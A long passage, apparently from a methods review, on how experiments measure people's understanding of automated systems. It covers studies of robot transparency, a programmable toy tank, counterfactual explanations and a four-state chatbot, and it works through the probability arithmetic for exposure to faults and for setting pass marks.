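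The parcel sorter and Marvin's payoffs show how this happens. Suppose a participant has learned to check small red parcels and accept the sorter's answer on the rest. Over one parcel of each type, that earns 6 × 4 = 24 cents. An update then corrects the small red parcels but makes the sorter fail on large blue starred ones, which raises its accuracy from 75% to 87.5%. If the participant carries on as before, five accepted answers will be right and one wrong, which earns 5 × 4 − 16 = 4 cents. The update is 83% compatible with the old version, since the sorter still gets five of the six types it used to get right.

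### The order of right and wrong cases

The same fault can first appear early or late. In 2021, Nourani and colleagues reported that people who first saw an AI succeed relied on it too much, while those who first saw it fail underestimated it. However, a 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues found no effect of order on trust.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with more people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that a fictitious AI had supposedly placed around a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images, and the AI placed the box correctly in 60% of them. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

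The order of the errors made little difference. Its effect was clearest on hard images where the AI had put its box in the wrong place. On these, the participant's final box overlapped the AI's by 19% on average in the group that saw most of the errors early, and by 24% in the other two groups. Early errors seem to have made people slightly less willing to accept later ones. All three groups gave the AI almost the same ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness.

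In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the researchers had updated the AI in between. The AI's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, and the second session was the same for everyone. Agreement with the AI in the second session was 63%, 62% and 61% respectively. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update. A researcher who plants a change partway through should therefore expect the results to depend on whether participants are told about it.

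These findings may not apply to a game like Marvin's. People could often see whether a box was around a face, so they had little need to remember the AI's earlier performance. The order effect appeared on the hard images, which were more difficult to check. In Marvin's game, participants could not judge an object by looking at it and had to rely on their experience of earlier rounds. Order could well matter more there, and an experimenter can guard against order effects by giving each participant a different random order.

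### How many cases to show

Another problem with random orders is that some participants may never see the fault. Small red parcels make up two of the eight types. If all types are equally likely, each parcel has a 75% chance of not showing the fault, and the chance that none of ten parcels shows it is 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. If the fault also requires a star, it affects only one type, and the chance of missing it in ten parcels rises to 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%. In a group of 25 people, one or two would never see the first fault and six or seven would never see the second. Marking them wrong for not reporting it would count them as having understood the system poorly, when they were just never shown the fault.

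If a fault affects a share q of cases, the probability that none of n random cases is affected is (1 − q)ⁿ. The experimenter can make this probability as small as necessary by increasing n.

Seeing the fault once is not enough to learn its boundary. A participant who has seen only a small red starred parcel go astray cannot know whether the star matters, just as Bansal's worker could not at first know whether colour mattered. To find out, the participant has to see small red parcels both with and without a star. The probability of missing at least one of these two kinds in n parcels is 2 × 0.875ⁿ − 0.75ⁿ.

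| What the participant needs to see | Chance of missing it in 10 parcels | Parcels needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Any small red parcel | 5.6% | 11 |
| A small red starred parcel | 26% | 23 |
| Both a starred and a plain small red parcel | 47% | 28 |

These numbers are higher if the fault occurs only some of the time. If the sorter misdirects only 70% of small red parcels, a participant who sees ten parcels has about a 15% chance of never seeing the fault, and needs to see 16 to bring this below 5%. The calculation also assumes that participants find out about every error. If they override the sorter and never learn which lane it would have chosen, that parcel does not count.

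The experimenter can keep sessions short by showing the faulty types more often, but this makes the sorter seem less reliable than it would be with an ordinary mix of parcels. The method is still useful for comparing faults, because showing small red starred parcels twice as often gives the group with the rarer fault as many errors to learn from as the other group.

Another solution is to show all eight types once, in random order, before repeating any. Everyone then sees both kinds of small red parcel within the first eight, but the last parcel in each set becomes predictable. Strickland and colleagues point out a similar flaw in the ship experiments. The adviser gave a fixed number of right answers in each block, so a right answer made the next answer slightly less likely to be right. The students' estimates nevertheless went up after right answers, so few of them can have been exploiting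 this pattern.

Random cases are impractical for finding very rare faults. If one message in a thousand set off a hidden behaviour in a chatbot, a participant would have to send about 3,000 random messages to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With a trained agent, the experimenter may also have to run the agent many times to estimate how often the fault appears.

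## Letting participants watch, test or read the system

Participants who can only watch the parcel sorter may have to wait a long time to see a rare fault. Those who can choose the inputs can send a small red parcel as soon as they suspect that the sorter mishandles such parcels. Those who can read the sorter's rules may not need to see any parcels at all. Watching, testing and reading give participants different evidence, so each lets them reject different wrong explanations.

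If a system sorts parcels by colour, but every red parcel so far has been large and every blue one small, participants who only watch can't rule out size until they see an exception, such as a large blue parcel. Participants who can test the system can send that parcel themselves, if they think colour might matter. Participants who read the rule "if a parcel is red, send it to lane A" can rule out size immediately.

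Testing cannot distinguish between mechanisms that behave identically, such as this sorter and one that only has a list giving the lane for each of the eight types. A participant who read both systems would see the difference, and would know that the list has no entry for a medium-sized red parcel.

| Way of learning | Evidence | Explanations it can rule out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
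| Watching | Cases that happen to come up | Those that conflict with a case shown | Rival explanations may differ only on cases not shown |
| Testing | Cases the participant chooses | Any that predict a different result for some input | The participant may not think of the right test |
| Reading the rules | The rules themselves | Any that contradict the rules | The participant may misjudge what the rules lead to |
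| Reading the internal state | Which part of the system is active | Those that involve the wrong part | The participant may not know what activates it |

Researchers have studied these ways of learning with very different systems, so comparing success rates across their studies would not show which is best.

### Watching a predator choose its path

*Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* (Wise, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with a total of 510 people. Each player moved a robot around a grid of hexagonal cells, collecting coins and avoiding a predator. The predator liked one of three things: trees, red ground or the player's robot. Its preference stayed the same throughout, but every game had a new map.

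The predator chose its moves by a fixed formula:

value of a cell = the highest, over all possible moves, of (reward for the move + 0.9 × value of the next cell)

The reward is 1 if the next cell contains what the predator likes, and 0 otherwise. The factor of 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. This rule is short, but a single move can be misleading. A predator that likes trees would walk away from a lone tree beside it to reach a clump three steps away in the other direction. Going straight to the clump is worth 8.1, while visiting the lone tree first is worth about 7.6. Someone who saw only the first step might conclude that the predator disliked trees.

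In the first experiment, 150 people predicted each of the predator's moves before seeing it. Their predictions were well above chance for all three preferences, and improved within games and from one game to the next. After each game, participants rated how much the predator liked each of the three things. All but one participant gave more accurate ratings than would be expected from someone who had learned nothing.

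The new maps helped rule out the possibility that people had only memorised the predator's habits. Wise and colleagues compared two models of people's predictions. The habit model learned which of the six directions the predator tended to move in, wherever it was, while the goal model calculated the best move from the predator's preference. The goal model fitted much better than the habit model, but a mixture of the two fitted best, with an average weight of 0.87 on the goal model.

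The habit model was a weak rival because it ignored the map. The goal model started with the correct preference, so its success does not explain how people discovered that preference. The researchers used the participants' ratings to test several models of this discovery. The best one weighed possible preferences against the predator's moves, but it accounted for little of the variation in the ratings (adjusted R² = 0.09).

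The task was also easier than working out an unfamiliar system from scratch. The predator never moved at random, and the researchers told participants that it liked one of three things. Participants therefore had only three explanations to choose between, and the maps gave them plenty of chances to tell these apart. If every tree had stood on red ground, even a perfect observer could not have told a liking for trees from a liking for red ground.

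The other two experiments tested how people planned their own routes around the predator. In the third experiment, with 280 people, some players saw the predator's preference on a gauge before they started and others had to infer it. Both groups spent about the same amount of time in the area with the most coins. Wise and colleagues suggest that people may have inferred the preference so quickly that being told it made little difference. Players kept away more when the predator's moves were partly random, and so not fully predictable from watching.

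### Testing an unknown key

BigTrak was a programmable toy tank. Its user typed in up to sixteen instructions, such as "forward 2" or "fire 3", and pressed a key to run them. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, Klahr and Dunbar (1988) used it to study how people discover what an unfamiliar function does. *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (Dunbar and Klahr, 1988) describes those experiments with adults and adds one with children.

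In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates with some programming experience learned every key except one, marked RPT. The researchers told them that RPT was a repeat key, that it took a number and that it could appear only once in a program. The students then had 45 minutes to find out how it worked by writing programs and watching the tank, thinking aloud as they went. They had to state a first guess before using the key.

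The correct rule is that "RPT N" repeats the last N instructions once. None of the 20 participants guessed this at the start, and 17 assumed that N was the number of repetitions, as in commands such as "fire 3". Whether a program could reveal this mistake depended on its length and the value of N. The table compares five programs by how many of four common wrong explanations each fails to rule out.

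| Program | What the tank repeats | Wrong explanations that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Forward 1, RPT 1 | Forward 1 | Whole program N times; last instruction N times; whole program once; last instruction once |
| Forward 1, fire 1, right 15, RPT 1 | Right 15 | Last instruction N times; last instruction once |
| Forward 1, fire 1, right 15, RPT 2 | Fire 1, right 15 | None |
| Forward 1, fire 1, right 15, RPT 3 | All three instructions | Whole program once |
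| Fire 1, RPT 6 | Fire 1 | Whole program once; last instruction once |

The simplest program, with one instruction and RPT 1, is the least informative, because a careful person who starts with it will see the result they expected whichever of these explanations they believe. The most informative programs have at least three instructions and an N greater than 1 but smaller than the number of instructions.

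Nineteen of the 20 students found the rule, in an average of about 20 minutes. Dunbar and Klahr divided the students into two groups by how they found it. Thirteen "Experimenters" abandoned the idea that N was the number of repetitions, then tried different programs without a stated hypothesis until one of the informative kind revealed the answer. Seven "Theorists" worked out the new role of N without needing such a program. They had seen the tank sometimes repeat one instruction and sometimes the whole program, so they reasoned that N might determine how much it repeated.

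For example, one student first predicted that "forward 2, RPT 2" would move the tank six feet, but it moved four. He then decided that the RPT key repeated the last instruction N times, and a program with RPT 1 seemed to confirm it. When he tried "forward 2, left 30, RPT 4", he expected a long turn to the left, but the tank ran both instructions again, once. He called this strange, ran the program a second time, and proposed the correct rule. He tried a longer program with RPT 2, which ruled out the alternatives, only after proposing the rule.

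Theorists took an average of 11 minutes and 9 experiments, while Experimenters took 24 minutes and 18 experiments. This does not prove that theorising is the better strategy, because the researchers assigned the labels afterwards, according to how each student reached the answer. Students who happened to think of the right idea early would have finished sooner and counted as Theorists.

The second experiment gives better evidence that thinking of alternatives first can help. Before touching the key, ten other students had to list as many ways it might work as they could. Five listed the correct rule. All ten then found it by testing, in an average of 6 minutes and 6 experiments. These students were not part of the random assignment that divided the first 20, and the 6 minutes exclude the time spent making lists, but the difference is large. Asking participants for their hypotheses beforehand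 may therefore change how well they learn.

The third experiment gave the task to 22 children aged 8 to 11 who had each had 45 hours of programming lessons. Only two found the rule. Fourteen were certain that they had found it, but twelve of them were wrong.

The children failed even though they ran the most informative kind of program as often as the adults did, in 17% of cases. They interpreted the results differently. After seeing RPT 2 produce one repetition, some concluded that the key repeated the program N − 1 times, or N ÷ 2 times. Three who saw the tank repeat the last two instructions decided that it always repeated the last two, N times. The children tended to explain the latest result without checking whether the explanation fitted earlier ones. Choosing the inputs helped only those who compared the results with each other.

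### More control over explanations

Giving people more to adjust does not always give them better evidence. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, studied this with 64 students in Karlsruhe, who had half an hour to find out which features a classifier used. The features were labelled only with letters so that nobody could guess the answer from general knowledge. In the artificial training data, A, B and C determined the outcome, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it.

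Participants could choose any of ten cases and press a button to see ten counterfactuals, versions of the case with small changes that reversed the classifier's verdict. They could do this as often as they liked. One group always got counterfactuals produced with the same settings. For the second group, the computer changed the settings at random each time. The third group controlled the settings with sliders, which made each feature more or less likely to change or excluded it.

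The group with sliders explored the most. Its members chose a case or requested counterfactuals 124 times on average, compared with 63 in the group with fixed settings. Yet the three groups did about equally well on a test of which features mattered and what the classifier would do with new cases. They scored 7.7 out of 10 with fixed settings, 7.7 with random settings and 7.4 with sliders. The slider group was the most frustrated and rated its own understanding at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the fixed group.

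With only about 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in test scores. The sliders may also have had little to add, because participants with fixed settings could probably see which features mattered by noticing which ones kept changing. The program looked for the smallest changes that would reverse the verdict, so it did not need to change D or E if the classifier ignored them.

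The sliders did allow one good test of whether D and E affected the verdict. A participant could exclude A, B and C and ask for counterfactuals. If D and E had no effect, the program would find no counterfactuals and display an error message. Participants with sliders excluded features about a third of the time, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to simplify the task. Some may have been running tests like this one, but the researchers could not tell because they did not ask participants to think aloud.

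No group could enter its own cases, so the study tested control over explanations, not free choice of inputs. To isolate the benefit of choosing inputs, an experimenter could let one person test the system and show another person the same cases in the same order, so that the cases could not account for any difference between the two people.

### Reading a robot's priorities

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017, *Improving Robot Transparency*) built the R5 robot to search a space for people. It runs on six "drives", each with a condition that activates it. A higher-priority drive can interrupt a lower-priority one. The table lists the drives from highest to lowest priority.

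| Drive | When it becomes active | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Its priority has risen enough over time and the robot is near an obstacle | Shuts down for a while to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops and signals for help |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but not scanning ahead | Starts scanning |
| Detect Human | The robot has moved far enough since it last found a person, is near an obstacle and senses heat | Moves and flashes coloured lights to get the person to move, which confirms that someone is there |
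| Emergency Avoid | Its corner sensors detect something close by | Reverses and turns |
| Roam | The robot is not asleep | Drives around, steering clear of obstacles |

The researchers tested whether people understood the robot better if they could see which drives were active. In the online study, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen with a researcher. For 23 of them, the video included a diagram in which each of the six drives lit up as it became active. Nobody explained the diagram. Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. A researcher who did not know which video each participant had seen scored each answer 0, 1 or 2.

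Participants who saw only the robot scored 1.86 out of 6 on average, and those who also saw the diagram scored 3.39. The researchers also asked why the robot stopped every so often, but dropped this question because most people thought it referred to the robot's brief pauses for scanning, not its sleep.

The researchers repeated the study with 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol, who watched the real robot for at least three minutes. They turned the display on for some periods and off for others. Visitors scored 1.89 without the display and 3.52 with it. The researchers had reworded the question about stopping and now counted it. This should have raised the maximum score to 8, but they still reported the scores out of 6. The comparison between the two groups of visitors is sound, but their scores may not be directly comparable with the online ones.

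Without the diagram, many people thought the robot was more complicated than it was, much as Braitenberg predicted. Even with it, some made elaborate guesses. People with science or engineering degrees suggested that R5 was making a 3D map, looking for certain colours or preparing to throw something into a bucket. The diagram gave viewers good reason to reject such ideas, since it showed no drive for mapping or throwing.

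Part of the improvement may have come from the labels. A viewer who saw "Detect Human" light up could answer that the robot was looking for people without understanding how the drives worked together. The diagram also showed only the top level of the plan, so viewers could see that the robot was trying to detect a person but could not see the three conditions that had triggered this. A question such as "Would it flash its lights at a warm radiator?" would have tested whether they understood those conditions.

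Online, 65% of people who saw the display said that the robot was thinking, compared with 36% of those who did not, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wortham and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the display made it plainer that R5 was a machine. They suggest that people were surprised by how many steps the robot needed to get around. In person, the figures were 56% and 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The display did not change people's judgements of the robot's intelligence in either study.

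The display made visitors more confident. In person, 89% of those who saw it said they understood what the robot was trying to do, compared with 50% of those who did not. Online, the figures were 74% and 68%, too close to count as a difference, although the display improved the scores about as much as it did in person.

In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had the robot announce its drives aloud, since a screen is not always practical. This improved people's understanding about as much as the display did. In his doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, Wortham (2018) reports that speech also made people who watched the robot on video much more confident that they understood it. He warns that a talking robot might deceive people more easily than a silent one. A simple bee-like cover also improved understanding, but it drew attention away from the information about the drives and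 made that information less useful.

Average accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of the thesis's experiments, so even people who could see or hear what the robot was doing internally got a lot wrong.

### Reading the code

People can have complete access to a system's rules and still miss what follows from them. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) taught 598 people a simple language in which coloured blocks control how a robot moves through a maze. About 60% had never programmed. Participants then watched pairs of robots in the same maze, with each robot's program shown beside it, and chose the better program.

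Some pairs of robots behaved identically in the maze but had programs that would succeed in very different numbers of other mazes. For example, one program could follow a path round a right-hand bend. Another was almost the same but always turned right twice in a row, so it could solve only mazes with a straight path to the goal. In a maze with a straight path, an observer could tell the two apart only by reading their code.

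In the first experiment, participants chose the program that could solve more mazes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose a robot that reached the goal faster 96% of the time, and a shorter program 89% of the time when the behaviour was the same. Bigelow and Ullman conclude that people judge a machine by how it works as well as by what it does.

The question of which program is "better" has no correct answer, so these choices show what people value but not whether they understood the code. In the second experiment, the researchers asked half of the participants which program would solve more mazes, and estimated the correct answer by running the programs on a large sample of mazes. These participants were right 63% of the time. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, only about a quarter of the answers came from knowledge.

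The same people could follow a program through a particular maze. In a check before the main task, they picked which of two programs would solve a given maze, and were right at least 94% of the time on average. The check was meant to be easy, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed two or more of its five questions. Working out what a program will do in one maze is also a much smaller task than judging how it would do in thousands.

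Participants seem to have relied on the length of the code to judge which program would solve more mazes. When two programs solved about the same number, participants chose the longer one 56% of the time. Yet a program of only five blocks that keeps following the wall solved more than 90% of the mazes in the researchers' sample.

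## Testing prediction, explanation and control

Most people could trace a robot's program through one maze, but many misjudged how the same program would do in other mazes. Researchers therefore learn more about what people understand by asking more than one kind of question. They can test prediction by asking what the system will do next, explanation by asking which earlier input caused an outcome, and control by asking which input would achieve a goal.

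The parcel sorter that closes lane A after ten large parcels can be used to test prediction, explanation and control. To test prediction, a worker could be asked where the second parcel will go if lane A holds nine large parcels and two more arrive. The answer is lane B. To test explanation, the worker could be asked whether that parcel went to lane B because of its own size or because of the parcel before it. The answer is the parcel before it, which was the tenth in lane A. To test control, the worker could be asked how to get the next large parcel into lane A. The answer is to empty the lane. All three answers follow from one rule, but a worker could learn that emptying the lane helps without knowing why. Repairing a faulty sorter would be a harder test.

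Tikhonov and DeDeo (2023), in *Prediction, Explanation, and Control*, compared all three abilities on the same system. They started from a ranking by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which prediction requires only knowing which things tend to go together. Control also requires knowing what actions do, and explanation requires imagining what would have happened if something had been different. If this ranking matches how people think, people should find prediction easiest and explanation hardest.

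### A chatbot with four states

The system was a chatbot built as a finite-state machine. It had four states, each shown to the participant as an emoji, and the participant could reply with either of two other emoji, a or b. This gave eight combinations of state and reply to learn. Two had an uncertain result on the "easy" machine and five on the "hard" one. For example, sending a to the easy machine in state 2 had a 60% chance of producing state 0 and a 40% chance of producing state 3.

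Participants exchanged 45 messages with the chatbot in any way they liked, then answered 20 questions. Each question showed a short piece of conversation and offered two answers. In the table, P(2, b → 3) is the probability that the chatbot moves to state 3 if it is in state 2 and receives reply b.

| Test | Conversation shown | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1, a, 2, b, ? | Which of two states comes next? | The state s with the higher P(2, b → s) |
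| Explanation | 1, a, 2, b, 3 | Which reply caused state 3? | The first reply if P(1, b → 2) × P(2, b → 3) is lower than P(1, a → 2) × P(2, a → 3), otherwise the second |
| Control | 1, a, 2, ?, 3 | Which reply will most likely lead to state 3? | The reply r with the higher P(2, r → 3) |

The explanation rule changes one reply at a time. The first product in the table is the probability of the same states if the participant had begun with b instead of a, and the second is their probability if only the later reply had been different. The cause is the reply whose change would have made those states less likely.

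Half of the questions hid the middle state. The participant then had to consider every state the chatbot might have passed through. For prediction, the probability of ending in state s is

Σₖ P(1, a → k) × P(k, b → s)

where k runs over the possible middle states. Hidden explanation questions need the same kind of sum for each changed reply. Hidden control questions also concealed the replies, and asked which of two pairs of replies would be more likely to reach the goal.

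The correct answer is always the more probable one, even if the chatbot sometimes does something else. A participant who knows the machine perfectly can therefore score 100%, even though nobody could predict every message.

Marking explanations also requires a definition of "cause", and people may not share the experimenter's. When the middle state is visible, only conversations that pass through that state count under the rule. Suppose a conversation starts in state 1, moves to state 2 after reply a, and then to state 3 after reply b. In state 1, a always leads to state 2, while b leads there 20% of the time and otherwise to state 4. In state 2, a leads to state 3 50% of the time. Changing the first reply would therefore preserve the conversation less often than changing the second, so under the rule, the first reply is the cause. But b always leads to state 3 from both state 2 and state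 4, so the chatbot would have reached state 3 whichever reply came first. A participant who noticed this and chose the second reply would lose the mark. An experimenter can leave out questions on which the two definitions disagree.

### Comparing answers with the evidence each person saw

With 45 messages spread over eight combinations, a participant tries each combination fewer than six times on average. If a combination leads to one state 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, there is a 32% chance that the less likely state comes up more often in five tries. A participant who sees this has good reason to give an answer that is wrong for the machine, so marking it wrong would penalise sound reasoning from an unlucky sample.

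Tikhonov and DeDeo worked out the correct answers from what each person had seen. To estimate P(2, b → 3), they divided the number of times state 3 had followed reply b in state 2 by the number of times that person had sent b in state 2. If someone had never tried a combination of state and reply, Tikhonov and DeDeo treated all four next states as equally likely.

They then measured how strongly this evidence favoured one answer over the other:

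R = log[(P₁ + ε) / (P₂ + ε)]

P₁ is the probability of the better-supported answer and P₂ is that of the other. The small constant ε keeps R finite when P₂ is zero. R is zero when the evidence favours neither answer. In these experiments it reached 2.4 when one answer was certain, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.1. With that ε, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an R of only 0.34.

A second formula gives the probability of choosing the better-supported answer:

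p = e^(βR) / (e^(βR) + e^(−βR))

Here β is the person's sensitivity to the evidence. At β = 0 the person guesses. At β = 1 they answer about 66% of the 60–40 questions correctly and 99% of those with a certain answer. At β = 0.25 the figures are 54% and 77%. Two people with the same β can get quite different scores if one receives harder questions, so comparing β instead of raw scores adjusts for question difficulty.

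The method assumes that people remember everything they saw. A participant who has forgotten half the conversation will have a low β, just like one who remembers it all but reasons badly. Marking answers against the evidence each person had seen, rather than the machine's true rules, also made little difference on average. *Prediction, Explanation, and Control Under Free Exploration* (Tikhonov and DeDeo, 2023), a shorter paper on the first 97 participants, reports accuracy of about 60% either way.

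### Control came out best

Of those 97 people, one in ten did not believe the questions had right answers, and 57% thought they had done no better than guessing. Tikhonov and DeDeo repeated the experiment with 266 others, who answered five sample questions during the learning phase and found out whether they were right. The sample questions did not change accuracy, so the researchers combined the two groups into one of 363.

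| Machine and question | Control | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, middle state visible | 79% | 74% | 61% |
| Hard, middle state visible | 69% | 49% | 54% |
| Hard, middle state hidden | 61% | 51% | 49% |

On the easy machine, people were clearly worse at explanation, but the gap between control and prediction could be due to chance. Among the first 97 people, prediction had been highest, at 81%. On the hard machine, only control was above guessing for both visible and hidden questions.

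The hard machine's results do not fit Pearl's ranking, which puts prediction below control. They are also odd because visible prediction and control questions both depend on a single step of the conversation. Tikhonov and DeDeo suggest that free exploration favoured control, since participants had spent the learning phase choosing replies. The test for those in the control condition was therefore much like their practice.

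The low explanation score on the easy machine fits the ranking, and the researchers take it as support for the idea that imagining alternatives is hard. But much of the gap may come from extra arithmetic. When the middle state was visible, explanation questions depended on two steps of the conversation, while the other tests depended on one. When the middle state was hidden, all three tests involved two steps, and their scores on the easy machine no longer differed reliably.

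Some differences between the tests do not depend on human weaknesses. Tikhonov, Marzen and DeDeo, in *How Predictive Minds Explain and Control Dynamical Systems*, trained neural networks to predict simple systems of this kind. The networks were often better at explanation and control than at prediction, the only task they had been trained for.

### Ignoring less likely paths

In tests with hidden questions, people seemed to follow only the most likely path the chatbot might have taken, instead of adding up all the possible paths. Tikhonov and DeDeo call this shortcut alternative neglect.

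For example, suppose the hard machine is in state 2 and receives reply a twice. After the first reply, there is a 60% chance that it is in state 0 and a 40% chance that it is in state 3. State 0 always leads to state 2, so the first path cannot end in state 0. From state 3, reply a leads to state 0 with probability 0.4. The probability of finishing in state 0 is therefore

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

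Someone who considers only the more likely first step thinks that the chatbot has gone to state 0 and must now leave it. They therefore estimate the probability of it finishing there as zero, when the correct probability is 0.16.

This error doesn't always produce a wrong answer. If the choices for the final state are 2 and 0, the shortcut and the full calculation both favour state 2. The two methods disagree when several unlikely paths lead to the same outcome. For example, another chatbot might move to state X with probability 0.6 and to state Y with probability 0.4. From X it smiles 60% of the time and frowns 40%, while from Y it always frowns. The probability of a frown is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64, but a person who ignores Y will expect a smile. An experimenter needs questions like this one to detect the shortcut.

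On the hard machine, the shortcut described people's answers to hidden questions better than the full calculation did in all three tests. On the easy machine, the shortcut was also better for prediction and control, but the full calculation fitted the explanation answers slightly better. When information was hidden on the hard machine, control stayed about ten percentage points ahead, so the abstract's statement that performance became equal across the tests is too simple. Sensitivity to evidence became similar across the tests on that machine only when the researchers assumed that people were using the shortcut.

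Tikhonov and DeDeo see some sense in the shortcut, because people easily make mistakes when adding up many paths in their heads, and the most likely path often gives the right answer.

### Blaming the latest input

People chose the later of the two replies 58% of the time in the explanation test and 64% of the time in a further experiment. They had been warned in the instructions that the earlier reply could be the cause, since in some states the next reply makes no difference.

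This recency bias also appears in everyday judgements. People are more inclined to credit a basketball win to the last basket than to the first, although both added points. When either event would have been enough by itself, people favour the earlier one instead.

The bias towards the latest input can distort scores as well as explanations. If the latest input is the cause in 70% of the questions, a participant who always chooses it will score 70% without knowing anything about the machine. The experimenter should make each input position the correct answer equally often, and report how often people chose the latest input alongside their accuracy.

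### Does one ability predict another?

If prediction, explanation and control all draw on the same mental model, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the others. Tikhonov and DeDeo tested this by giving 240 people all three tests after 60 practice messages. They found only weak correlations. On the easy machine, people who were better at prediction tended to be slightly better at control and, when the middle state was visible, at explanation.

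The tests were probably too short to show stronger correlations. The researchers asked only five questions of each type to avoid tiring people. To illustrate the problem, they imagine a group in which some people have a mental model that makes them 70% accurate at both prediction and control, while the others guess. The mental model accounts for every real difference between people in this group, but luck on five questions would reduce the expected correlation between prediction and control scores to about 0.17. Ten questions would raise it to about 0.29, and by the same reasoning, even twenty would leave it below 0.5. The weak correlations therefore cannot show whether people use one mental model or several separate skills.

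### Training people on one test

Another way to look for a shared mental model is to train people on one test and see whether they improve at the others. In their last experiment, Tikhonov and DeDeo gave participants only 16 free messages, then asked them questions of one kind, with feedback after each answer. The 210 people who reached 65% accuracy on either the visible or the hidden questions then took the other two tests without feedback.

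People trained in control did better than guessing at both prediction and explanation, whether or not the middle state was visible. According to the results section, people trained in prediction could also control the chatbot, and possibly explain it. People trained in explanation showed some transfer when the middle state was visible but struggled when it was hidden. The abstract reports no transfer from training in prediction or explanation, but the results section is the better guide because it gives separate estimates for each combination of training and test.

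Experiments with other systems also suggest that control training is somewhat more useful, but their results on prediction conflict. In Osman and Speekenbrink's *Prediction and Control in a Dynamic Environment* (2012), some people learned by changing a system's inputs to control its output, and others by predicting the output as the inputs changed. After a short familiarisation, those who had learned by predicting controlled the system as well as those who had practised control. Across the paper's two studies, however, those who had practised control had an overall advantage.

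Mathew, Bernier and Danion (2018), in *Asymmetrical Relationship between Prediction and Control during Visuomotor Adaptation*, found a sharper difference between prediction and control in a movement task. Twenty-four people used a joystick with its on-screen effect rotated by 90 degrees. In the control task, they kept a cursor on a moving target. In the prediction task, they moved a dot about at random and tried to follow it with their eyes. Practising control made prediction much easier, but practising prediction did not detectably help with control. The prediction task never required them to steer the dot to a particular place, so they didn't need to learn how. This is a motor skill and may have little to do with reasoning about a chatbot.

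Tikhonov and DeDeo conclude that teaching people to control a system is the most effective way to give them a general mental model of it. However, in a similar conversation task in a thesis by Geddes (1997), people who looked for a pattern learned explicit rules, while people who aimed for control remembered individual cases. Remembering cases may be enough for the emoji chatbot, because there are only eight combinations, and someone who recalls what usually followed each one has all the information needed for all three tests. Transfer between the tests therefore does not show that people learned anything more abstract.

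### Setting a pass mark

The training experiment also depends on whether the people who passed had learned anything. Each attempt consisted of 15 questions, each with two possible answers, so the 65% pass mark meant getting at least 10 right. Someone guessing would do this about 15% of the time. Participants had up to three attempts at the visible questions and three at the hidden ones, and needed to pass only one of the six, so someone who guessed throughout would have had a 62% chance of passing.

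Only 25 participants failed, so most were not guessing. Of those 25, 16 were learning to explain, eight to predict and one to control. Sixteen failures are about what we would expect if 43 people learning to explain had guessed, in which case the other 27 guessers passed. The same calculation suggests that about 13 people passed prediction training by guessing, and two passed control training that way. These figures are rough because feedback helped people improve between attempts. Even so, explanation training may have transferred poorly partly because more of the people who passed it had learned little.

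The chance that a guesser gets at least m of n two-option questions right is

Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, for k from m to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions are right. A pass mark should keep this chance low without failing too many people who know something.

| Questions | Pass mark | Guesser passes | Person with 70% accuracy passes | Person with 80% accuracy passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
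| 15 | 10 | 15% | 72% | 94% |
| 20 | 13 | 13% | 77% | 97% |
| 20 | 15 | 2% | 42% | 80% |
| 40 | 27 | 2% | 70% | 98% |

A pass mark of 15 out of 20 keeps out almost all guessers, but it also fails more than half of the people whose true accuracy is 70%. Doubling the number of questions solves much of this problem but makes the session longer. The pass mark needs to be higher if people can make repeated attempts. With three attempts at 15 out of 20, a guesser's chance of passing rises to 6%, and raising the mark to 16 brings it back to about 2%.

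The same arithmetic applies when researchers pick out their best participants. Tikhonov and DeDeo's paper on the first 97 people reports that around 20% answered the hardest questions with 80% to 90% accuracy. Each combination of machine and test had only about 16 people, so 20% is about three. With ten hidden questions each, roughly one of those 16 would get eight or more right by luck.

The chance of succeeding without understanding the rules varies between tests. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let 517 people explore small grid worlds with programmed rules. Participants then had to predict a hidden part of the screen, notice when a rule changed, or reach a target arrangement. The prediction test had six options, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. For the target test, the researchers ran a program that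 pressed keys at random. It reached the target within 1,000 steps 40% of the time on average, and every time in nine of the 43 worlds, so a participant could succeed in those nine without understanding the rules.

Warrier and colleagues report a human score of 90%. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores, rather than the average, to represent someone who was making an effort. In the prediction test, the human score for a problem is therefore 100% if at least five of the twenty choose the right option. If all twenty guessed among the six options, this would happen 23% of the time. The score shows what the more successful participants can do, so a researcher who wants to know how many people understood a system needs the individual results.

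### Controlling a system without being able to describe it

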